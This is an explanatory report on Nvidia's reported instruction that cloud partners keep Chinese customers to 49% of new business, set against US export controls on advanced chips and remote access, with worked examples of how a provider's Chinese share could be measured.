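# Nvidia's 49% Limit on Cloud Partners' Chinese Business: Terms, Enforcement and US Export Rules

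## Why Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad

Nvidia is a US company that designs processors for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many of its chips go to cloud providers, which install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told these providers to keep Chinese customers to no more than 49% of their business under new contracts. This limit ("the cap") is an instruction from a supplier to its customers. On the day of the report, US export law set no ceiling on the share of a foreign cloud provider's business that could come from China.

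The cap affects a trade that Chinese AI developers depend on. Many of them train their models on computing capacity rented from providers outside China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese companies. Until 19 November 2026 it did much less to restrict their use of the same chips in other companies' data centers.

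### From Nvidia to the renter

Nvidia designs its chips and pays specialised factories to make them. A finished chip can reach a data centre directly from Nvidia or through a seller, meaning another company, such as a server maker or a distributor, that supplies Nvidia chips to cloud providers. Server makers, such as Super Micro, build the chips into complete machines with memory, networking and cooling.

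The last buyer in this chain is the cloud partner, which installs Nvidia chips in data centres and rents out their computing power. Some cloud partners also sell many other services, such as storage and databases. Providers that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds.

The last party is the renter, a company that wants to train a model. It signs a contract for a number of servers over a period, sends its data and code to them over a network, and retrieves the trained model when the work is done. The chips stay where they are, and the provider still owns them. Using chips this way is usually called "remote access" in US export policy.

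One such chain can span four countries. Suppose a Singapore company owns a data centre in Malaysia, buys its servers from a US manufacturer and rents them to a developer in Shanghai. Nvidia does business with the server maker and probably with the Singapore company, but it has sold nothing to the Shanghai developer, and no chip has entered China. In early November 2026, whether this arrangement needed US government permission depended on which of these companies received the hardware.

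### US export law on 3 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exporting sensitive technology. It controls these exports mainly through licences, which companies must obtain before supplying controlled items to certain places or customers. The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties within a foreign country. They also apply to many chips that foreign factories make with US technology, so a supplier cannot avoid them just by shipping from Taiwan or Singapore.

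An applicant's chance of getting a licence depends partly on the review policy that BIS publishes for each kind of transaction. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve the request.

BIS sorts chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation (the number of binary digits in each value processed). A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. Multiplying by bit length lets BIS compare chips that do many low-precision calculations with chips that do fewer, more precise ones.

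The controls on China date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on advanced computing chips, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS has widened them since, "albeit in fits and starts", as Morrison Foerster, a law firm, put it in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left its text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that companies were meanwhile unsure whether parts of the rule that only restated older BIS guidance still applied.

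An older principle, the headquarters test, still held. BIS treats a company as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buying unit is. The regulations define this using Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Hong Kong counts as part of China under these rules, and Macau is named separately. A Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou company is therefore a Chinese buyer, and anyone who wanted to supply it with advanced Nvidia chips in Singapore needed a licence, just as for a delivery to Hangzhou.

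#### The January 2026 policy on the H200

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews applications to export some chips to users in China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data to and from its working memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Applications for faster chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

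In return, the exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the Chinese sale, and that the work will not draw factory capacity away from chips of similar or greater power for US users. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample of each shipment in the country before the shipment leaves. BIS also limits total shipments of each chip model to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity shipped to customers for use in the United States. If US customers have received 100,000 units, China and Macau together may receive 50,000, or a third of the combined total. This limit is unrelated to Nvidia's 49% cap, which concerns the customers of an individual cloud provider.

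The January relaxation did not make it easier for Chinese companies to own chips abroad. A Chinese company could now seek H200s for use in Shanghai with some prospect of success, but if its subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur sought the same chips, officials would still apply a presumption of denial. The same presumption would apply if a supplier wanted to send H200s to China from a third country, because the new policy covers only exports from the United States.

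The policy also guaranteed Chinese companies little at home. BIS expected it to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, and officials would still use their judgement on each one. Stan reports that Beijing had also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, about a year before the cap became public, to support domestic suppliers. As Stan describes it, the ban did not cover private data centres.

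Licences under the January policy do carry conditions on remote access. The company in China that receives the chips must check who its customers are and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. BIS was therefore collecting information on remote users ten months before it regulated remote access to foreign data centres generally, but it could do so only when someone applied for a licence.

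#### The May 2026 guidance on overseas subsidiaries

In May 2026 the Commerce Department again addressed Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, this time with guidance. According to an August Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the guidance aimed to keep advanced AI chips from these subsidiaries. It came amid concern that Nvidia's Blackwell processors, a generation newer than the H200, might have gone to Chinese-linked companies in countries such as Malaysia despite the restrictions, the report said.

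Beijing criticised the guidance. Lawyers, however, saw it as more a clarification than a new curb, since existing rules already kept overseas subsidiaries from buying such chips freely (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). Their reading fits the January policy, which had expressly kept the presumption of denial for these subsidiaries four months earlier. After the long uncertainty over the AI Diffusion Rule, the guidance arguably meant that a seller in Singapore or Malaysia could no longer plausibly claim to have thought that a locally registered buyer with a Chinese parent was allowed to buy the chips.

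#### Why renting needed no licence

All these rules governed the supply of chips, and a company that rents chips in someone else's data centre does not receive them. If the Hangzhou company's Singapore subsidiary bought a thousand advanced chips, the supplier needed a licence and would probably not get one. If a Malaysian-owned provider bought the same chips for its data centre in Johor and rented them to that subsidiary, the hardware went to a Malaysian company, and BIS did not then enforce a licence requirement on advanced chips for Malaysia. Cloud providers built a business on the general understanding that neither the provider's purchase nor the rental needed a licence.

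BIS's later documents largely support this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 ("the remote access rule"), presents the licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale as a new control and "a logical extension of existing controls". The accompanying announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Both descriptions suggest that the earlier controls did not already cover this kind of remote access.

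Still, the understanding was less secure than it looked. Morrison Foerster warn that in the same rule BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects to which Chinese companies had remote access. Some of the room for dispute may come from a difference in wording. The review policy of January 2026 refers to supplying chips "to" an entity with a Chinese headquarters or parent, whereas in November BIS described the existing law as requiring a licence to supply chips "for" such an entity. Under the first wording, a Malaysian provider that buys its own servers is a Malaysian customer. Under the second, one could argue that servers bought to fill a single Chinese tenant's order were always "for" the tenant, whoever owned them. That argument would pose little risk to a provider with varied customers, but more to one that had built a data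 centre around one Chinese contract.

### How much Chinese companies rent

The size of the trade is harder to establish than its legal basis. Stan writes that "many" Chinese technology companies rely on rented capacity abroad but does not name them or give quantities, and the BIS announcement of November 2026 contains no estimate. The available figures measure related activity rather than Chinese renting itself, so each needs careful interpretation.

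Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, bought Nvidia chips worth more than $4.8bn over two years, according to earlier press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). These purchases indicate how big a single Asian provider could become, but they don't show who rented the chips or how much of the capacity Chinese customers used. US authorities are also investigating whether some of Megaspeed's hardware went to China, which would count as diversion rather than renting abroad.

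Nvidia's screening of its customers is another indication. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips, after stepping up checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in the preceding months. More than half of its previous customers, particularly neoclouds, had failed the first review, though they could reapply. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If the report is right, Nvidia had doubts about a large part of the region's small providers. But the figure is a count of companies, so a neocloud with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands, and a company could presumably fail the review for reasons other than its Chinese customers.

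In November 2026, BIS singled out Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as carrying a higher than normal risk of chip diversion. All but Brazil are in South-East Asia, as are the places named in the Megaspeed inquiry and, apart from Japan, those covered by Nvidia's screening. The list reflects the risk that chips will be sent on illegally, so a country could host a lot of lawful renting without appearing on it, and Japan may be one such country.

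These figures suggest that Chinese demand for rented Nvidia chips was large enough for US officials to write a rule about it, and that much of the supply that worried them was in South-East Asia. They do not show what share of the region's capacity Chinese customers were renting in November 2026, so they cannot show how many cloud partners were above 49%.

### Pressure on Nvidia before the report

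By then, Washington had been pressing Nvidia for months over where its chips ended up. The Financial Times described that pressure as the background to the customer screening of August 2026, and reported that the Commerce Department provided oversight and political backing for the checks. Stan's account of the newspaper's November report gives no motive for the cap. The two cases that follow were part of the context in which Nvidia acted, but it is unclear whether they were a cause.

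In one case, earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5bn worth of Nvidia AI servers into China, Stan reports. The charges have not yet been tested in court. The alleged smuggling differs from renting because it involves physically delivering servers to China, which has required a licence since 2022. The case is relevant to Nvidia because it may sell chips to a reputable US server maker and still not know where the finished machines go.

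The other case is Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026), a Reuters report, describes it as an official Nvidia cloud partner with priority access to the company's chips. The Department of Justice (2026) gave the following dates in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, published on 17 November 2026. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export control violations, after its monitoring had found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

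Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed about seventeen months before the cap became public. That is slightly hard to reconcile with the reported purchases of $4.8bn over two years. If those two years ended in November 2026, either Megaspeed did most of its buying in the first few months, or it kept getting chips by other routes after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The joint statement includes no purchase figures that would settle the question.

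Singapore's police and customs have also been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about server purchases, Evertiq reports. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether anyone had then sent them elsewhere. In February 2026 the police concluded that there was not enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence, but warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role in the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls and has cooperated with the US authorities. It has hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

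The case grew much larger after 3 November, but Nvidia had already communicated its cap by then, so these later events cannot explain it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November and was back in the post on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The same day, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand and applies to every item under US export rules, with a presumption that licence applications will be denied. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but made no finding that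 they had done so. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his country's investigation into Megaspeed was continuing.

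## What Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners

The Financial Times reported on 3 November 2026, citing five people familiar with the matter, that Nvidia told its cloud partners about the cap orally. Journalists who summarized the report do not identify the five people or say whether they worked for Nvidia, its partners or neither. Most of what is publicly known about the cap comes from the newspaper's unnamed sources.

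### The reported terms

The central term, in Stan's account of the report, is that cloud providers must sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, which leaves at most 49% for Chinese ones. Summaries in Ukrainian (InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським клієнтам*, 2026) and Russian (ServerNews' *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем*, 2026) also give the figure as a share of services.

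"Services" is a vague term. If sales of storage, databases and software count, a provider with a broad business could rent most of its Nvidia chips to Chinese companies and still meet the minimum.

#### New contracts only

Stan reports that the cap applies to new contracts, not existing agreements. InternetUA and Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) describe the exempt agreements as leases. A provider that had already rented most of a data centre to a Chinese developer would not have to end that lease.

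Some of these leases are very large. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips from the US company Oracle, according to ServerNews, and ByteDance, which created TikTok, had secured access to 36,000 through Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian provider. Both deals came before the Financial Times report, so the exemption would probably cover them.

The reported terms don't make clear whether old leases still count towards a partner's Chinese share. Suppose a provider already rents 70% of its capacity to Chinese companies and wants to sign one more Chinese customer. If the 49% limit applies to its whole business, it has to turn away new Chinese customers until its other sales bring the Chinese share within the limit. If the limit applies only to business signed since the instruction, it can accept the customer, provided it also signs slightly more non-Chinese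 business.

The starting date is vague too. Radar Digital and InternetUA report that Nvidia passed on the instruction over the months before November, so it may well have reached partners at different times. A lease signed in September could then count as an existing agreement for one provider and a new contract for another.

#### Worldwide scope

The cap applies to Nvidia's customers worldwide, not just to data centres in Asia, according to InternetUA and ServerNews. Its practical effect would be much more local, and Radar Digital points to South-East Asia, where Chinese companies account for a significant share of demand for AI computing. A small provider in Malaysia could exceed the limit with a single contract, while Oracle has so many other customers that even Tencent's order would be unlikely to bring the Chinese share of its business close to 49%.

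One operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers, especially outside the United States. The operator said that strict enforcement of the cap would damage its business and could force data centres to scale back. It spoke of strict enforcement as a possibility, which suggests that it did not yet know whether Nvidia would enforce the cap strictly.

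#### No earlier limit of this kind

Stan reports that Nvidia had not imposed such a restriction before, but it had restricted its customers in other ways. Megaspeed had been on its "no sell" list since June 2025, and *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) described its list of approved Asian buyers as early as 14 July 2026. Those lists determine who may buy Nvidia's chips, while the cap concerns the customers who then rent them from an approved buyer.

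The two kinds of restriction may still be connected. ServerNews reports that the screening of Asian buyers reduced the smuggling of Nvidia hardware into China, and that Chinese technology companies then had to look for capacity to rent from foreign providers. If so, the cap limits rentals that Nvidia's earlier measures had encouraged. But Chinese companies were already renting abroad before the screening, so it cannot be the only reason for the demand.

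#### Delivery by word of mouth

According to Stan, Nvidia's sales force and regional teams told partners about the requirement in conversation and issued no written instructions. InternetUA adds that the same teams monitor whether partners comply, which Stan and ServerNews do not mention.

Because nothing was in writing, partners may have heard different versions of the cap. One salesperson might have described it as a share of services and another as a share of chips, and each partner would reasonably have taken what it heard as the rule. Some of the differences between press accounts could therefore come from what Nvidia's staff said, though loose paraphrasing by journalists would explain them just as well. A partner's own notes of the conversation are probably the closest thing it has to a written version of the cap.

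### Original reporting and repetition

Many outlets published the 51% figure within days, mostly at second hand. Stan, ServerNews, InternetUA and Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*) all cite the Financial Times for the terms, and InternetUA credits its text to another Ukrainian site, mind.ua. Their agreement does not make the figure more certain, because they all took it from the same report.

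The US technology news site The Information cited three of its own sources as saying that Nvidia had not applied the guidance as a rigid rule, according to Radar Digital. Nvidia had also begun asking for information about the end users of its chips.

This is the best available evidence that Nvidia gave its partners some such instruction, because people who describe how loosely a company applies its guidance assume that the guidance exists. The confirmation is incomplete, because the three sources may include some of the Financial Times' five, and Radar Digital does not report whether they confirmed the 51% figure or any of the other terms.

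The two reports differ most on whether the cap is mandatory. They can both be right, since the Financial Times' sources described what Nvidia told its partners and The Information's described how Nvidia acted on it. A supplier can state a firm requirement and still tolerate a good customer's failure to meet it. But the difference matters a lot to a provider with, say, 60% Chinese business. Under a strict rule, it must turn down Chinese customers or risk its supply of chips. Under flexible guidance, it may only have to explain who its customers are and show that the Chinese share is falling. Radar Digital treats the question as open, and uses "requires" in its headline but "guidance" in its text.

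### The replies from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report when the news agency AFP asked about it. In a statement quoted by Stan, the company argued that the United States would lose the AI race unless its infrastructure "wins worldwide". In a fuller version from ServerNews, a spokesperson said US developers need a foundation of data centres and cloud infrastructure built on American chips to compete in the world market. The spokesperson also said that US policy encourages cloud services around the world to use American infrastructure, and that this strengthens the country's position and creates jobs at home.

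The statement, as reported in these accounts, does not mention Chinese customers or any percentage. If anything, it is an argument for selling more American computing abroad, which is slightly at odds with an instruction that would make some foreign providers turn business away. Nvidia could have reconciled the two by arguing that the cap keeps most of each provider's capacity for customers outside China, but it did not.

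Nvidia had an easy opportunity to deny the report and did not, which is weak evidence that the report is right. If Nvidia had given no such instruction, it would have had good reason to reassure its customers. But companies often decline to discuss their dealings with customers, whether or not a report is accurate.

Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the report and that China wanted businesses of any nationality to have "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" conditions. She did not claim to have looked into the report, so her answer is not evidence for or against its accuracy. Her response was milder than Beijing's reaction to the US remote access rule later that month, when China threatened countermeasures, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

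### Competing wordings

Many headlines restated the 51% minimum for non-Chinese companies as a 49% maximum for Chinese ones. The two are equivalent if every customer is clearly Chinese or non-Chinese. The reported terms do not specify how to classify joint ventures or foreign companies with large Chinese shareholders.

Accounts of the cap also differ on what the percentage measures. According to outlets retelling its report, the Financial Times refers to services. Tom's Hardware writes that operators must track the share of their "overall business" that comes from Chinese companies and keep it to 49%. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a "51% non-China revenue threshold". The headline of Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, refers to a "51% non-Chinese quota" without giving a unit.

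The choice of unit can change a provider's result. For example, if Chinese renters pay more per chip than other customers, their share of revenue will be higher than their share of chips. Udinmwen's phrase is not good evidence that Nvidia specified revenue, because a journalist may naturally have read "sell 51% of their services" that way.

The reports also differ slightly over who counts as Chinese. Stan and InternetUA refer to companies that are not Chinese, while ServerNews refers to companies not connected with China, which seems to exclude a Singapore firm with a large Chinese investor. Udinmwen's "non-China revenue" could mean money earned outside China, in which case payments from a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary might count towards the 51%. US export law addresses this problem with the headquarters test, but none of these accounts indicates that Nvidia adopted it.

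#### CNBC's account

A different version appeared on 26 November, when CNBC, a US business news channel, reported on the conditions that sellers of Nvidia chips were setting for neoclouds. According to Stan's summary of that report, Nvidia had said it would not sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI work) to Chinese firms.

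This version is measured in chips, while the Financial Times' version is measured in services. Its threshold is also slightly looser, since a provider with exactly half its business in China would meet it but miss the newspaper's 51% minimum. Of these wordings, only this one includes a consequence, which is that Nvidia would refuse to sell to a provider over the limit. The Financial Times' version, as others retell it, doesn't say what happens if a partner fails to comply.

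There is too little evidence to treat CNBC's account as independent confirmation of the cap. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, but Stan's summary attributes a separate, stricter condition to them, under which sellers refused to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Stan gives no source for the sentence on Nvidia's own limit. She links it to her 3 November article about the Financial Times report, which suggests that she, at least, took it to be the limit described in that report.

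The new details could mean that CNBC had heard about the limit separately, perhaps from a seller who remembered it as a share of GPUs. Equally, someone at CNBC or in Stan's summary could have paraphrased loosely, turning 49% into half and services into chips. The phrase "had said" is weak evidence either way, since Nvidia had declined to confirm the cap to AFP and did not immediately respond to CNBC. If Nvidia did say it, it presumably told its customers privately.

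#### Whether the cap still stood in late November

All the detailed accounts of the cap describe Nvidia's position on or before 3 November. On 26 November the Financial Times reported a much broader instruction. Nvidia had told server manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

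While the halt lasts, a provider in those countries gains little by keeping its Chinese share below 49%, at least for new servers. The halt does not mean that Nvidia has withdrawn the cap, which reportedly applies worldwide and could matter in the region again if shipments resume.

### Known and unknown terms

The table sets out the terms that a partner would need in order to comply, as the accounts above give them.

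| Term | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Reported | New contracts only; existing leases stay as they are |
| Geographic scope | Reported | Worldwide |
| Form of the instruction | Reported | Spoken, through Nvidia's sales force and regional teams |
| Threshold | Reported inconsistently | At least 51% non-Chinese in the Financial Times; no more than half Chinese in CNBC's account, as Stan summarises it |
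| Unit of measurement | Reported inconsistently | Services (Financial Times), overall business (Tom's Hardware), revenue (Udinmwen) or GPUs (CNBC) |
| Whether it is mandatory | Reported inconsistently | A requirement in the Financial Times; not a rigid rule in The Information, according to Radar Digital |
| Penalty | Reported inconsistently | Refusal to sell in CNBC's account; none in the retellings of the Financial Times report |
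| Definition of a Chinese customer | Not reported | Unclear for foreign subsidiaries, joint ventures and companies with Chinese investors |
| Starting date | Not reported | Only that Nvidia passed on the instruction in the months before November 2026 |
| Measurement period | Not reported | Could be a month, a year or the life of a contract |
| Business measured | Not reported | Could be the whole corporate group, one subsidiary or one data centre; old leases may or may not count |
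| Exceptions | Not reported | None known apart from existing agreements |

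## How to work out a provider's Chinese share

A provider's Chinese share is a fraction:

Chinese share = business with Chinese customers ÷ all the business that the cap covers

Under the Financial Times' version of the cap, a provider complies if its Chinese share is 49% or less. The reported terms don't define the numerator or the denominator, so a provider's share on any given day can differ depending on how it is calculated. A total ban is simpler to apply. According to Stan, some sellers refuse to supply neoclouds that have any Chinese renters. Those sellers need to know which customers are Chinese, but they don't need to calculate a share.

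### Which customers count as Chinese

A provider could classify its customers by where they are registered, where they have their headquarters, who owns them or where their users are.

Registration is the easiest to check, because it is shown on a company certificate, but it misses a lot. Tencent's and Alibaba's parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands, so a provider that looked only at registration could class two of China's largest technology groups as non-Chinese, along with all their subsidiaries in Singapore.

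The headquarters test in US export law covers these companies. It would probably also apply to a Shanghai-headquartered subsidiary of a German carmaker.

An ownership test needs a percentage threshold. A joint venture in Kuala Lumpur that is 40% owned by a Chinese investor would count as Chinese at a threshold of 25% but not at 50%. Under the remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China when they check customers, though the licence requirement depends on headquarters.

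Some links to China do not involve shares. Singapore filings described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report, show that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian firm with ties to Megaspeed, received money from Alibaba's Apex Enterprise Solutions. If the money was a loan, it gave Alibaba no stake in Speedmatrix. A renter in that position would be Malaysian by registration and ownership, and also by headquarters if it was managed from Malaysia. It would count as Chinese only under a very broad test, such as one based on ServerNews' phrase about companies not connected with China.

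Classifying users by location can give almost the opposite result from the headquarters test. A Hangzhou group's engineers in Singapore would count as non-Chinese users, and a US company's engineers in Shanghai would count as Chinese ones.

The table applies the four tests to an invented provider that rents out 10,000 chips. The ownership column uses a threshold of 25%.

| Customer | Chips | Registration | Headquarters | Ownership | Users |
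|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer in Shanghai | 2,000 | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Hangzhou group, with engineers in Singapore | 2,500 | Not Chinese | Chinese | Chinese | Not Chinese |
| Malaysian joint venture, 40% Chinese-owned | 500 | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Chinese | Not Chinese |
| US company with engineers in Shanghai | 500 | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Chinese |
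| Singapore-owned reseller that does not name its users | 1,000 | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Unknown |
| Other customers with no link to China | 3,500 | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Not Chinese | Not Chinese |
| **Chinese share** | **10,000** | **20%** | **45%** | **50%** | **25% to 35%** |

The reseller could change the result under the other tests too. If the provider instead counts the companies that use the chips, and they all have Chinese parents, the share under the headquarters test rises from 45% to 55%.

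Counting a reseller's final users instead of the reseller itself can also lower the Chinese share. AsiaOne reports that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure Nvidia capacity overseas. If it did so and rented the chips to retailers in Indonesia, the direct customer would be Chinese but the final users would not. The remote access rule covers such chains because it applies to both direct and indirect access, and to computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. The accounts of the cap contain no such language.

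The cap's reported wording refers to selling to non-Chinese "companies", which suggests that the customer's nationality matters rather than the location of its users. The wording does not say how to determine that nationality. The headquarters test is probably the safest working assumption, because Nvidia already has to apply it to its own sales, and since 19 November cloud partners have needed the same information about their customers to comply with US law. A careful provider would also count a reseller's chips toward the Chinese share until the reseller names its users. The Information reported that Nvidia had begun asking about end users, which suggests that the reseller's own address would not satisfy the company.

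### Which contracts and data centres count

The cap reportedly applies to new contracts, which could mean either the provider's orders for chips or the leases it signs with renters. Leases are more likely, because InternetUA contrasts future contracts with existing rental agreements. But a single lease normally has one customer, so it cannot be 49% Chinese. Nvidia would have to add up many leases, or look at all the customers who rent the chips from one order.

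An invented example shows how much this choice affects the result. A provider has 10,000 chips and rents 7,000 of them to Chinese companies and 3,000 to others. It orders another 4,000 and expects to rent them all out under new leases.

If the cap covers only the new chips, Chinese customers may rent 49% of the 4,000, which is 1,960. The provider could then rent 8,960 of its 14,000 chips, or 64%, to Chinese companies and still comply with the cap.

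If the cap covers the whole fleet, renting all 4,000 new chips to non-Chinese companies would still leave the Chinese share at 7,000 out of 14,000, or 50%. That exceeds a 49% cap but satisfies the "no more than half" rule in CNBC's account. To reach 49% without ending any Chinese leases, the provider would have to order 4,286 chips instead of 4,000 and rent all of them to non-Chinese companies.

A provider's Chinese share also depends on whether it is measured at each data centre or across the whole company. Suppose another provider has 5,000 chips in Johor and 5,000 in Osaka, and rents 4,000 of the Johor chips and 500 of the Osaka chips to Chinese companies. Its Chinese share is 80% in Johor, 10% in Osaka and 45% overall. A 49% cap on each site would stop it from taking new Chinese customers in Johor, while a company-wide cap would still let it take some.

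According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold in the US remote access rule applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work and data closely enough to operate as one. Nvidia's cap appears to apply to the provider as a whole, since Stan refers to a provider's "services" and Tom's Hardware to its "overall business", and neither mentions individual data centres.

If the share is measured across the whole company, the result depends on which sales are included. Suppose a provider earns $100m a year from renting out Nvidia chips, $70m of it from Chinese customers, and another $60m from selling storage and software to companies elsewhere. Its Chinese share is 70% of chip rentals but only about 44% of all sales. A literal reading of "services" would allow the lower figure, but that would be a strange result for a limit set by a chip supplier, and relying on it would be risky.

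Together, the reports best fit a share calculated across the whole company but counting only new leases. If old leases counted too, the provider in the first example could not sign any new Chinese customer, and the exemption for existing agreements would help it much less. However, the phrase "overall business" suggests that old leases do count, so the exemption may mean only that providers don't have to cancel them.

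### Chips, revenue, computing power or hours

Suppose, in a second invented example, that Chinese customers rent 45% of a provider's chips at $4 per chip per hour and other customers rent the rest at $3. For every 100 chips, the provider earns 45 × $4 = $180 an hour from Chinese customers and 55 × $3 = $165 from the others. The Chinese share of revenue is 180 ÷ 345, or about 52%. The provider meets the cap if Nvidia counts chips but exceeds it if Nvidia counts revenue.

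At these prices, Chinese customers could rent about 42% of the chips before their share of revenue passed 49%. If they kept 45% of the chips, the provider could charge them only about 17% more than its other customers, or roughly $3.52 an hour.

Chinese renters may well pay more, though the evidence is indirect. ServerNews reports that a set of Nvidia B300 chips sold in China for $2.8m, against an official international price of $600,000. Nvidia is not allowed to sell these chips in China, so the price reflects their scarcity there, and rents abroad may not have risen nearly as much. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity in early November because they feared new US restrictions. Such a rush would tend to push up their rents.

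But large customers often get a discount, and some Chinese customers are very large. If a single Chinese tenant rented 52% of a provider's chips at $2.50 an hour and everyone else paid $3, that tenant would account for about 47% of revenue. The provider would be over a 49% limit measured by chips but under one measured by revenue.

Counting chips gives an old chip the same weight as a new one. Measuring computing power would correct for that, for example by adding up the TPP of the chips each group rents. If Chinese customers rent 4,000 new chips and others rent 6,000 older ones with half the TPP, the Chinese share is 40% of the chips but 57% of the computing power.

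The difference could be large, because some reported Chinese rentals involve recent chips. Headlines on ServerNews describe a plan by Datasection, a Japanese neocloud, to supply Tencent with tens of thousands of B200 and B300 chips. They also describe the Chinese company INF Tech getting access to Blackwell chips through an Indonesian cloud. But none of the accounts of the cap mentions computing power, so it is the least likely measure unless Nvidia borrows it from US law.

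Measuring the share by hours of use could give another figure. A company training a large model may run its chips day and night, while one that answers customers' questions may leave many of them idle when demand is low. If Chinese customers rent 45% of the chips and use them 95% of the time, while other customers use theirs 70% of the time, the Chinese share of hours used is about 53%.

The verb "sell" in the reported wording slightly favours measuring the Chinese share by revenue, since companies usually measure sales in money. CNBC's version refers to GPUs, which favours measuring it by the number of GPUs, and Nvidia has an obvious interest in who uses its chips. Since neither reading is much stronger, a provider would do best to calculate both shares and keep the higher one within 49%.

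### Idle capacity, renewals and departures

The share can change without the provider signing a Chinese customer. In the first example, the provider adds 4,000 chips, bringing its fleet to 14,000, of which Chinese companies rent 7,000. When the new chips come online, before anyone rents them, the Chinese share is 50% of the chips the provider owns but still 70% of the chips it has rented out. If non-Chinese customers then rent 3,000 of the new chips, the Chinese share of rented chips falls to about 54%, while the share of owned chips stays at 50%.

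Counting idle chips therefore favours a provider that has bought more capacity than it can rent out. The reported wording probably excludes unrented chips, because the provider has not sold their services. A chip that a customer has paid to reserve but does not use counts towards revenue and rented chips, but not towards hours used.

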